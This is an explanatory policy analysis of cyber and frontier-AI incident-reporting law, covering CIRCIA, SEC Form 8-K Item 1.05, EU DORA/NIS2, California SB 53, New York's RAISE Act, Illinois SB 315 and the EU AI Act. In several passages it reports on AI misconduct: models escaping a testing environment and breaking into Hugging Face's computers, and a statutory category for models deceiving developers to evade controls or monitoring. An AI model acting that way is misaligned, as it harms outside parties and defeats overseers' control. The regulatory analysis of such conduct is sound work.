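Neither of the other two reports in the table is likely to qualify. The bank notice arrives in time but may be a short phone call, whereas CISA wants to know which systems the attackers entered, which weaknesses they used and how. A Form 8-K may arrive weeks after the attack, and the SEC deliberately left most technical detail out of it. Defence contractors' reports are a better candidate. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that contractors must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within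 72 hours. The exception will probably help most where another agency's rule already resembles CISA's. It would make little difference to bank notices or Form 8-Ks unless the bank agencies or the SEC rewrote their rules.

The exception also applies only to reports owed to CISA. A company that has reported to CISA must still report to its bank supervisor and, if the incident is material, to investors.

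Congress separately ordered federal agencies that receive incident reports to pass them to CISA within 24 hours. CISA may therefore receive a bank's notice from the bank's supervisor and still require a separate report from the bank, because the notice contains too little information.

CIRCIA exempts companies' incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act and generally bars regulators from using the reports to bring enforcement cases against them. As with bank examinations, companies receive protection in exchange for candour, but the protection covers only what they tell CISA. A regulator can still act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere, for instance from a company's Form 8-K. If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information and then issue a subpoena.

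### How the SEC dealt with conflicts

The SEC received more than 150 comment letters on the rule it proposed in March 2022. Many companies and trade associations feared that announcing an attack before containing it would alert the attackers and attract others. After the SEC adopted the rule, the US Chamber of Commerce said it departed from CIRCIA's confidential system and would harm victims before they could recover, according to National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down*.

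The SEC did not let companies delay disclosure until they had repaired the damage, but it reduced what they had to disclose. It dropped proposed requirements to say whether the attack was continuing, whether the company had fixed the problem and whether data had been taken. Companies must still describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. They may leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response. These changes probably protected companies more than any power to delay disclosure could, because they apply to every filing.

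#### Delay by the Attorney General

The SEC also let a company delay its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a further 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond these 120 days would require an exemption from the SEC.

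The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* predicted that the Attorney General would use this power to delay disclosure only in exceptional cases, leaving most companies to announce attacks they had not yet contained. The prediction looks right, since few delays have become public, but two of them show that the power can work.

AT&T learned in April 2024 that intruders had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and again in June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July, 12 weeks after learning of it.

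The network equipment company F5 learned in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen source code and information about weaknesses it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure in September. F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October and released software updates the same day, which CISA ordered federal agencies to install. An earlier announcement might have led other attackers to look for the same weaknesses before customers could protect themselves. But people who bought F5 shares between August and October did not know about the theft, and the shares fell by roughly a tenth the day after the announcement.

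The SEC did not give bank supervisors a similar power, though a commenter had asked it to let the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the OCC delay a filing that would endanger a bank or the financial system. The SEC preferred to deal with one official, and replied that supervisors could ask the Justice Department for a delay. They would have to show a risk to national security or public safety. A threat to the whole financial system might qualify, but fear of a run on one medium-sized bank probably would not.

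The SEC also rejected a suggestion that companies under investigation file a confidential report first and publish it later. SEC staff would then at least have known that a company was withholding an incident from investors.

#### The telecoms exception

The SEC reviewed the federal rules that commenters said would conflict with Item 1.05 and found only one conflict. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required telephone companies to report a breach of customer records to the Secret Service and the FBI, then wait seven business days before telling customers or the public. A listed telephone company could therefore have been required to disclose a breach on Form 8-K while the FCC's rule forbade it to do so.

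The SEC added a paragraph to Item 1.05 that lets such a company wait out the seven days if it notifies the SEC in writing. The exception became less necessary in December 2023, when the FCC voted to drop the mandatory wait five days before most companies had to start complying with Item 1.05. An agency that writes an exception around another agency's rule needs to check the exception whenever that rule changes.

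#### Why the SEC refused to go further

The SEC asked whether Item 1.05 directly conflicted with the other rules or impeded their purpose. Health-care companies, for example, have up to 60 days to notify patients of a data breach, and law enforcement can ask them to wait longer. The SEC reasoned that this delay covers only notices to patients, the media and the health department, so a company can tell investors earlier without breaking the health rule. That is true, but patients could then learn of an attack on their hospital from news coverage of its SEC filing, weeks before the hospital wrote to them.

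The SEC refused wider harmonisation mainly on the grounds that Item 1.05 "serves a different purpose". CISA uses confidential reports to warn other companies and organise a response, while investors need to know how much an attack may cost.

This argument justifies a separate public filing, but not every difference between the rules. For example, the SEC could have agreed with CISA on how companies should describe an incident and still decided for itself what investors see. It did promise to monitor CISA's rulemaking and consider changes later. It also told companies that they could warn the government or other firms immediately without conceding that the incident was material, which removed one reason to withhold information from CISA.

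### What investors learned from the filings

Companies have filed few Item 1.05 reports. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counted 80 Form 8-K filings about cyber incidents by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, and only 26 used Item 1.05. The source is a compliance website, so these figures are rough.

Companies can also use Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary announcements. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, from the data vendor sec-api.io, describes how Upbound used it to disclose attacks in 2026. Upbound said the attacks were "not material" on the facts it had and promised to reconsider if that changed.

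In the first months after the rule took effect, several companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 while saying they had not found any material effect. This made it hard for investors to tell serious attacks from minor ones. In May 2024 the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material and to report others under Item 8.01. That made Item 1.05 filings more informative, but a company reluctant to use Item 1.05 can now report an attack under Item 8.01 while it decides whether the attack is material.

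Early filings can contain very little information. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, filed under Item 1.05 on 22 February 2024, a day after discovering an attack on its payments business, Change Healthcare. The company said it suspected hackers associated with a foreign state and had not determined that the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. The attackers turned out to be a ransomware gang, and the attack cost the company about $3 billion that year. Investors learned quickly from the filing that something serious had happened, but they could not have estimated the cost from it.

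Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave investors more information in May 2025. Criminals had bribed some of its support staff for customer data and then demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. In its Item 1.05 filing, Coinbase estimated that repairs and repayments to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million. It could give a figure partly because it planned to compensate customers whom the criminals had tricked, so it had a definite expense to estimate.

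Filings as specific as Coinbase's seem to have been unusual. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed companies' disclosures from the rule's first year and found that fewer than one in ten described the incident's material impact. Companies may fill some of the gaps in later amendments. River Financial, for example, amended its June 2026 filing three times.

No one seems to have tested the rule as carefully as Christensen and colleagues tested the mining rule. Such a test would be difficult, because a fall in the share price after a filing may be a reaction to the attack itself, which investors might have heard about anyway. A good study would have to compare similar attacks with and without the duty to file. Many companies never disclosed their attacks before the rule, so researchers would have trouble finding attacks that carried no duty to file.

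The rule has also given criminals a new way to threaten victims. In November 2023 a ransomware gang claimed to have complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not filed an Item 1.05 report. Companies did not have to file these reports until December, so the requirement did not yet apply to MeridianLink. But a gang could use the same threat against a company that did have to file, and press it to pay before the deadline.

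### Where the American rules stood in late 2026

CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its final rule and had not published it by late 2026, more than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed public meetings on the rule until June 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). After missing its September target, CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

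Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* notes that other organisations do so voluntarily. In November, CISA issued a more detailed form for these reports, with standard terms for attackers' methods. If other agencies adopted the same terms, the reports they receive would be easier to compare, even without a common deadline.

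The breadth of CISA's proposal caused much of the trouble. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to report (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). Many commenters wanted narrower coverage and closer alignment with other agencies' rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements (Federal News Network, 2026, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*). Until CISA publishes the rule and its agreements with other agencies, companies cannot tell how many reports the exception will save them.

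Item 1.05 remained in force, but its future was uncertain. Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two Republican-appointed commissioners, had opposed it in 2023, and Republican appointees had since gained a majority at the SEC, as LexBlog notes. In 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the item. They petitioned again in April 2026 and also asked it to drop its requirement for annual reports on how companies manage cyber risks. As a fallback, they requested narrower rules and legal protection for statements about the future (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

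*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that the same groups want Congress to keep a law that protects companies when they share information about threats in confidence. This is consistent with their opposition to the SEC rule, because they accept telling the government and one another about attacks but object to telling the public before companies have dealt with them. But if the rule were scrapped, their members' shareholders would lose a disclosure that confidential reporting cannot replace.

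The SEC was planning to propose changes to Regulation S-K, its main set of rules on non-financial disclosure, in autumn 2026 (Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*). That regulation covers the annual reports on managing cyber risk, but the duty to report incidents is in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, so the SEC could change the annual duty without changing the incident duty. One idea was to let companies omit immaterial information throughout Regulation S-K. This would change little for incident reports, which are already required only when an incident is material.

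### The European Union's specialised law and proposed portal

The European Union used legislation to settle one of its largest reporting overlaps. Its general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires companies in important sectors to send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. Financial companies would otherwise have had to follow both these rules and those of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to them since January 2025.

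Lawmakers gave DORA priority over NIS2 for financial companies. A specialised EU law replaces NIS2's general duties if its requirements are at least equivalent in effect, and the legislation names DORA as such a law. A bank therefore reports a major incident to its financial supervisor under DORA alone, within four hours of classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The supervisor then passes details to other authorities, including cybersecurity authorities.

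This resembles CIRCIA's exception, but the EU's legislature decided on equivalence before the duties began, whereas CISA has to negotiate with each agency afterwards. A bank in the EU therefore knows in advance which law applies. The disadvantage is that lawmakers settle the question for a whole industry, so if the financial supervisors are slow to pass on reports, the cybersecurity authorities may have to wait until the law changes or the supervisors get faster.

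DORA leaves some other reporting duties in place. If attackers take personal data, a bank generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the attack would significantly affect its share price, a listed bank must also inform investors as soon as possible under EU market abuse law. That law lets the bank postpone the announcement to protect financial stability if the authority responsible for market disclosure consents after consulting the central bank or another stability authority. Item 1.05 gives American supervisors no comparable way to allow a delay.

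In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single reporting portal as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. A company would enter its information once, and the portal would send it to the authorities responsible under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and two other laws. The Commission also proposed giving companies 96 hours to report personal data breaches and requiring reports only when a breach is likely to create a high risk for the people affected.

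The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the portal, and the proposal allowed about 18 months after the law took effect to get it working. Even with immediate approval, it would not have opened until well into 2027, so companies were still reporting through separate channels in late 2026. The portal would let companies enter the same facts once instead of several times, but they would still have to apply each law's test of what to report. Listed companies would also still have to publish announcements to investors separately.

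## The first reporting laws for frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

Cyber reporting rules apply to AI developers only because, like other companies, they can be hacked. In October 2023, President Joe Biden created the first American reporting duty written for companies that train frontier models, and it lasted less than 15 months. Since then, states have made most of the American law on the subject. California's statute took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's were due to follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union's duties began in August 2025.

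### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the model from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response. If a test showed that a model could help build a weapon, the company would have had to report the result even if it never released the model.

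Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department had long used it to survey defence suppliers. Wilful refusal was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine was only $10,000. The Act generally kept companies' answers confidential. Critics argued that Congress had written the law for defence production and that Biden was stretching it to supervise commercial products. The reporting duty ended before a court ruled on the question.

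In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the power. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which it expected to cover no more than 15 companies. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had never specifically required the reports, so he could end them without legislation.

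The order is no longer in force, but its computing threshold inspired those in later American bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed state senator Scott Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener. That bill would also have regulated companies that supply computing power and required developers to be able to shut their models down.

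California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

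Lost share value does not count towards California's $1 billion threshold. If a model caused $100 million in property damage and its developer's shares then lost $50 billion in value, only the $100 million would count. Investors would have good reason to want to know about the incident, but they would have to rely on securities law for disclosure.

A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the frameworks. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the state laws because a developer can comply with a weak framework as easily as with a strong one.

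When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The public should therefore learn of a weapon finding, at least in summary, by the time the model comes out. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe the kind of information it removed.

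The law is weaker on models that a developer uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use". That phrase covers the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's systems more clearly than the risk that it could teach a stranger to make a pathogen. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model with pathogen knowledge posed little danger while only vetted employees used it, and so leave out of its summary a test result that Biden's order would have required it to report.

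SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban resembles Rule 10b-5, the SEC's anti-fraud rule, but it protects the public as well as investors and applies even if nobody buys or sells shares. A developer that promotes its safeguards while hiding a test in which they failed could face action by California's Attorney General even if it has no outside shareholders.

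Employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can take some findings to the Attorney General or "a federal authority". The law protects them from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The SEC is a federal authority, so such a report is one way a safety finding could reach it.

### Which incidents a developer must report

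The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

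Only the last can occur without harm, and it does not count if the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

Theft of a frontier model is not reportable under California's SB 53 until someone is hurt or a catastrophe follows. If a foreign government copied the weights and kept them on its own servers, the developer would not have to report the theft to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A listed developer might still have to disclose the theft to investors on Form 8-K if it was material. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts that lead to property damage.

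The first serious test of the definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Without an injury or a catastrophe, only the statute's clause on deception could apply, and breaking into another company's computers does not amount to deceiving the model's own developer.

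In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring duty would cover the right kind of event, but would not by itself require developers to report it. California would also have to change its definition of a reportable event before officials could count on hearing about the next one.

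### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

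The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word but shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may write rules requiring further reports or publications, so New York could require more than California without passing another law. According to CSIS, the RAISE Act is unusual among frontier AI laws in having no whistleblower protections.

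Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It covers the same four kinds of incident, sets the same 72-hour deadline, and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

The Illinois law goes further than the others by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea, according to CSIS. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and the developer from tying the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer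 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Officials would learn from these audits whether a developer did what it promised, but not necessarily whether the promises were good enough, because the developer still writes its own framework. The law also entitles Illinois officials to a redacted copy of the audit report and appears to give them no right to the full one, so they may learn no more from it than the public does. Bank examiners, by contrast, see the bank's own records.

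New York and Illinois will require large developers to register and to help pay for their own oversight. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, while a listed company need list only owners of 50 per cent or more. The legislatures probably set the higher threshold for listed companies because investors who hold more than 5 per cent of one must already report their holdings to the SEC. Here the states rely on securities disclosure without a clause deferring to it.

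The California, New York and Illinois laws add to a company's other legal duties instead of replacing them, so a report to state officials does not satisfy the SEC's requirements. The laws keep incident reports out of public records, but unlike bank supervisors' rules on examination findings, they do not forbid the developer to publish the facts itself. Officials in California and Illinois may pass reports to the federal government, and New York's office may pass them to other government bodies, but none of them is required to tell the SEC.

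### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

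Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. CSIS concluded that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law.

The Act does not define "undue delay", but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers specific deadlines. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security must send a first report within two days if its model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. The company must report a theft of model weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

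The Code also requires developers to send the AI Office a detailed report by the time a model goes on the market, including the results of risk tests and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. At release, the AI Office should therefore receive much more detail about a weapon finding than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it had to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act.

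The laws' main terms are as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add models |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
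| Trigger | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Serious incident; under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
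| Public? | Frameworks and release reports, but not incident reports | Same | Same, plus redacted audit reports | Not incident reports; the Code calls for some published summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

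Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model the day before and that a bystander was seriously injured, but that the danger has passed. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 March. The deadline in California would be 16 March. The deadline for reporting to the AI Office would also be 16 March if the developer had signed the Code and nothing else about the incident required an earlier report.

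The penalties differ much more than the deadlines. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The states' main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company that trained a frontier model but had less than $500 million in revenue would have to report incidents, but the statutes set no civil penalty if it doesn't.

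### SB 53's deference clause

The California Legislature expected that Congress might create its own reporting duty, and it allowed Cal OES to accept federal reporting in place of the state's by adopting a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. The federal measure must set a standard for reporting critical safety incidents that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide for any report to California.

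Once Cal OES has designated a federal rule, a developer that wants to use it must first declare this to Cal OES. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

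If the company breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer. Using the clause saves the company from filing one form, but could leave it worse off than if it had ignored the clause. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline, Cal OES designated the law, and a developer declared that it would rely on it, the developer would violate SB 53 by reporting an incident on the fifth day, although California's ordinary deadline would still be ten days away.

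The option of designating guidance is more unusual because it could let California enforce federal guidance, which is often voluntary. If Cal OES designated a guidance document from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a developer that chose to rely on it would have to follow it or face a state penalty.

The clause covers only incident reports. Whatever federal law required, a developer would still have to publish its framework and its release reports, and send Cal OES its quarterly summaries. Foreign laws cannot qualify, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count in California.

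Cal OES does not have to designate anything or explain a refusal, whereas section 12(i) requires a bank supervisor to match the SEC's rules or publish its reasons for not doing so. The California clause also lacks a condition found in CIRCIA, whose exception for cyber incidents applies only if the other agency has agreed to share its reports with CISA. If Cal OES designated a federal rule with no provision for sharing, California could give up its own reports without receiving the federal ones.

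Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule. The Cal OES web page that links to its reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, mentioned none in May 2026. Cal OES had little to designate, because Congress had passed no AI reporting law. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to their models, but CSIS describes that arrangement as voluntary, and it covers access before release rather than reports after an incident.

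#### The clauses in New York and Illinois

New York copied California's clause but fixed its biggest weakness by requiring a developer that relies on a federal rule to send New York's office a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. The developer still writes only one report, and the state still learns what happened. This seems clearly better than California's version, since sending a copy takes almost no extra work.

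The Illinois General Assembly made its clause broader but harder to use. The state's emergency management agency "shall" designate qualifying federal rules, so it has less discretion than Cal OES, and it can designate them on its website without adopting a regulation. A developer can satisfy the whole Illinois Act, including the duties to publish, by relying on a designated rule. But the federal rule must also require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. A federal law that required only incident reports could therefore qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois.

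Neither clause had come into force by November 2026. If Congress passes a reporting law, three state agencies will each have to decide whether it is equivalent, and they could disagree. Several of the federal bills would avoid this problem by displacing at least some of the state laws.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers. Its recommendations must align with any definitions in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. Only the Legislature can adopt them. The department invited comments until June 2026 for its first review, which is due by 1 January 2027 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*).

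### How the EU limits double reporting

The EU AI Act limits double reporting for a different group of products, which it calls high-risk AI systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 73, the company that supplies such a system must report serious incidents to a national authority. If another EU law already requires equivalent reporting from the company, the AI Act generally requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

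If diagnostic software sold as a medical device missed a tumour and the patient died, the manufacturer would report the death under medical device law. If the software also discriminated unlawfully against some patients, the manufacturer would report that under the AI Act. Injuries would still go to the medical regulator, which already understands them, and the AI Act would add reporting of a kind of harm that medical device law was not designed to catch.

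This division is more precise than the American deference clauses because it depends on the type of harm and does not treat one report as a substitute for another. Most of the high-risk duties had not begun by late 2026, so there was no experience of how well the division worked. Article 55, which requires frontier developers' reports about their models, has no similar exception, so a developer could have to report an incident to the AI Office that it had already reported to a cybersecurity authority.

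### Evidence of compliance

Outsiders can check whether developers publish the documents that SB 53 requires. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. But outsiders can't check the confidential reports. By May 2026, Cal OES had opened a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risks, but its page gave no count of either. No official figures, fines or lawsuits under SB 53 appear to have become public by November 2026.

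In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the best-known accusation of a violation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

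The dispute shows that a law holding companies to promises they wrote themselves may be hard to enforce. The Attorney General would have to prove what OpenAI's framework meant before showing that OpenAI had departed from it. A developer could write a vaguer framework to avoid such arguments, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard that would prevent this.

There is also little evidence from Europe. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it must keep the information they send it confidential. It does not seem to have published a count of incident reports or announced a formal request for information under its new powers.

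Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied much of the law's text, including its narrow definition of an incident, so a gap that California leaves open is likely to exist in all three states.

Cal OES must start producing summaries of incident reports in January 2027. New York's office follows in January 2028, and Illinois's agency has until January 2029. The summaries must combine the reports and remove names. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, officials may have to omit much of the detail to keep readers from guessing which company had the incident, and an investor in one of those companies would learn little from what was left.

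## What frontier developers told investors and officials, 2024–2026

Investors who want more than the states' anonymous summaries have to rely on what companies tell them directly. Google and Meta have filed reports with the SEC for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, began filing in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, while OpenAI remained private. That year, AI agents also accessed outside computer systems without permission, which left developers with embarrassing incidents to disclose.

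### AI in Form 8-K filings

Strauss and colleagues collected the broadest evidence on timely disclosure, 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from 1,741 companies. These filings rarely mentioned safety. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small language model, to classify the 7,440 filings with enough readable text. It judged 4,952 (two thirds) to be positive news, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

The study does not prove that companies hid bad news. Strauss and colleagues do not report having people check the model's labels, and a filing labeled "negative" might be about a cancelled contract. Nobody knows how many AI incidents these companies had, so the study can't show what share went unreported.

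In the study, companies describing the effects of AI mostly filed under Item 8.01, the heading for voluntary announcements. Strauss and colleagues infer that companies did not know where such news belonged, or when it was important enough to require a filing. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google together made only 56 of the filings, less than 1%. Companies of that size can absorb most AI failures without a material effect on their finances, so some of the firms with the most capable models had the least reason to file.

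Annual reports mention AI risks more often but give little detail. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56 per cent of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 reports, and an academic study that found such warnings superficial. SEC staff had repeatedly written to companies asking for specifics. The paper also describes a nearly exponential rise in class actions over misleading statements about AI, but its counts (7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025) are too small and cover too short a time to support that description.

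### A proposed 8-K item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an AI item to Form 8-K, modelled on Item 1.05, which covers cyber incidents. A company would have to file when its use of AI led to an event that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and a product that suddenly loses another company's model it depends on. A change to a model would require a filing only if it had such an effect.

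They would also require a section on AI in every annual report, covering how the company tests its systems, who is responsible for them and which suppliers it depends on. Companies would label the main facts in a machine-readable format so that analysts could compare them.

The proposal's suggestions for SEC guidance come closest to covering safety findings. Companies would watch for unusual changes in certain measurements, including how often their models produce harmful output and how often users get past the safeguards. After a sharp change, the company's lawyers would consider whether to file an 8-K, which would be required only if the company judged the change material.

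Suppose a listed developer finds in a test that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon. If it tightens the safeguards and releases the model on time, the proposed item would probably not apply. If it postpones the release by six months and loses a large contract, it would have to file, but it could describe the delay and the lost revenue while revealing little about what the test found.

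Strauss and colleagues expect the new AI item to work partly because they think the cyber rule worked. But few early cyber filings described the attack's material impact, and an AI item copied from that rule might have the same weakness.

### The advisory committee and the SEC's chairman

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act to advise the SEC on investors' interests, made a more modest proposal on 4 December 2025. It recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and describe how their boards oversee it, if they do. Companies would also report separately on how AI affected their internal operations and their dealings with consumers, where the effects were material.

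SEC chairman Paul Atkins objected that the existing principles-based rules already cover AI, because they require a company to disclose what is material about its business, whatever technology is involved. He did not want detailed new requirements each time an important technology appeared.

Atkins had a reasonable point about flexibility, since a definition of AI written in 2025 could soon be out of date. But the 7,856 filings that companies made under the principles he was defending contain very little about safety. His supporters could answer that few of the companies had a safety problem large enough to matter to investors. If so, the rules worked as intended, and requiring companies to disclose safety findings would take a different law.

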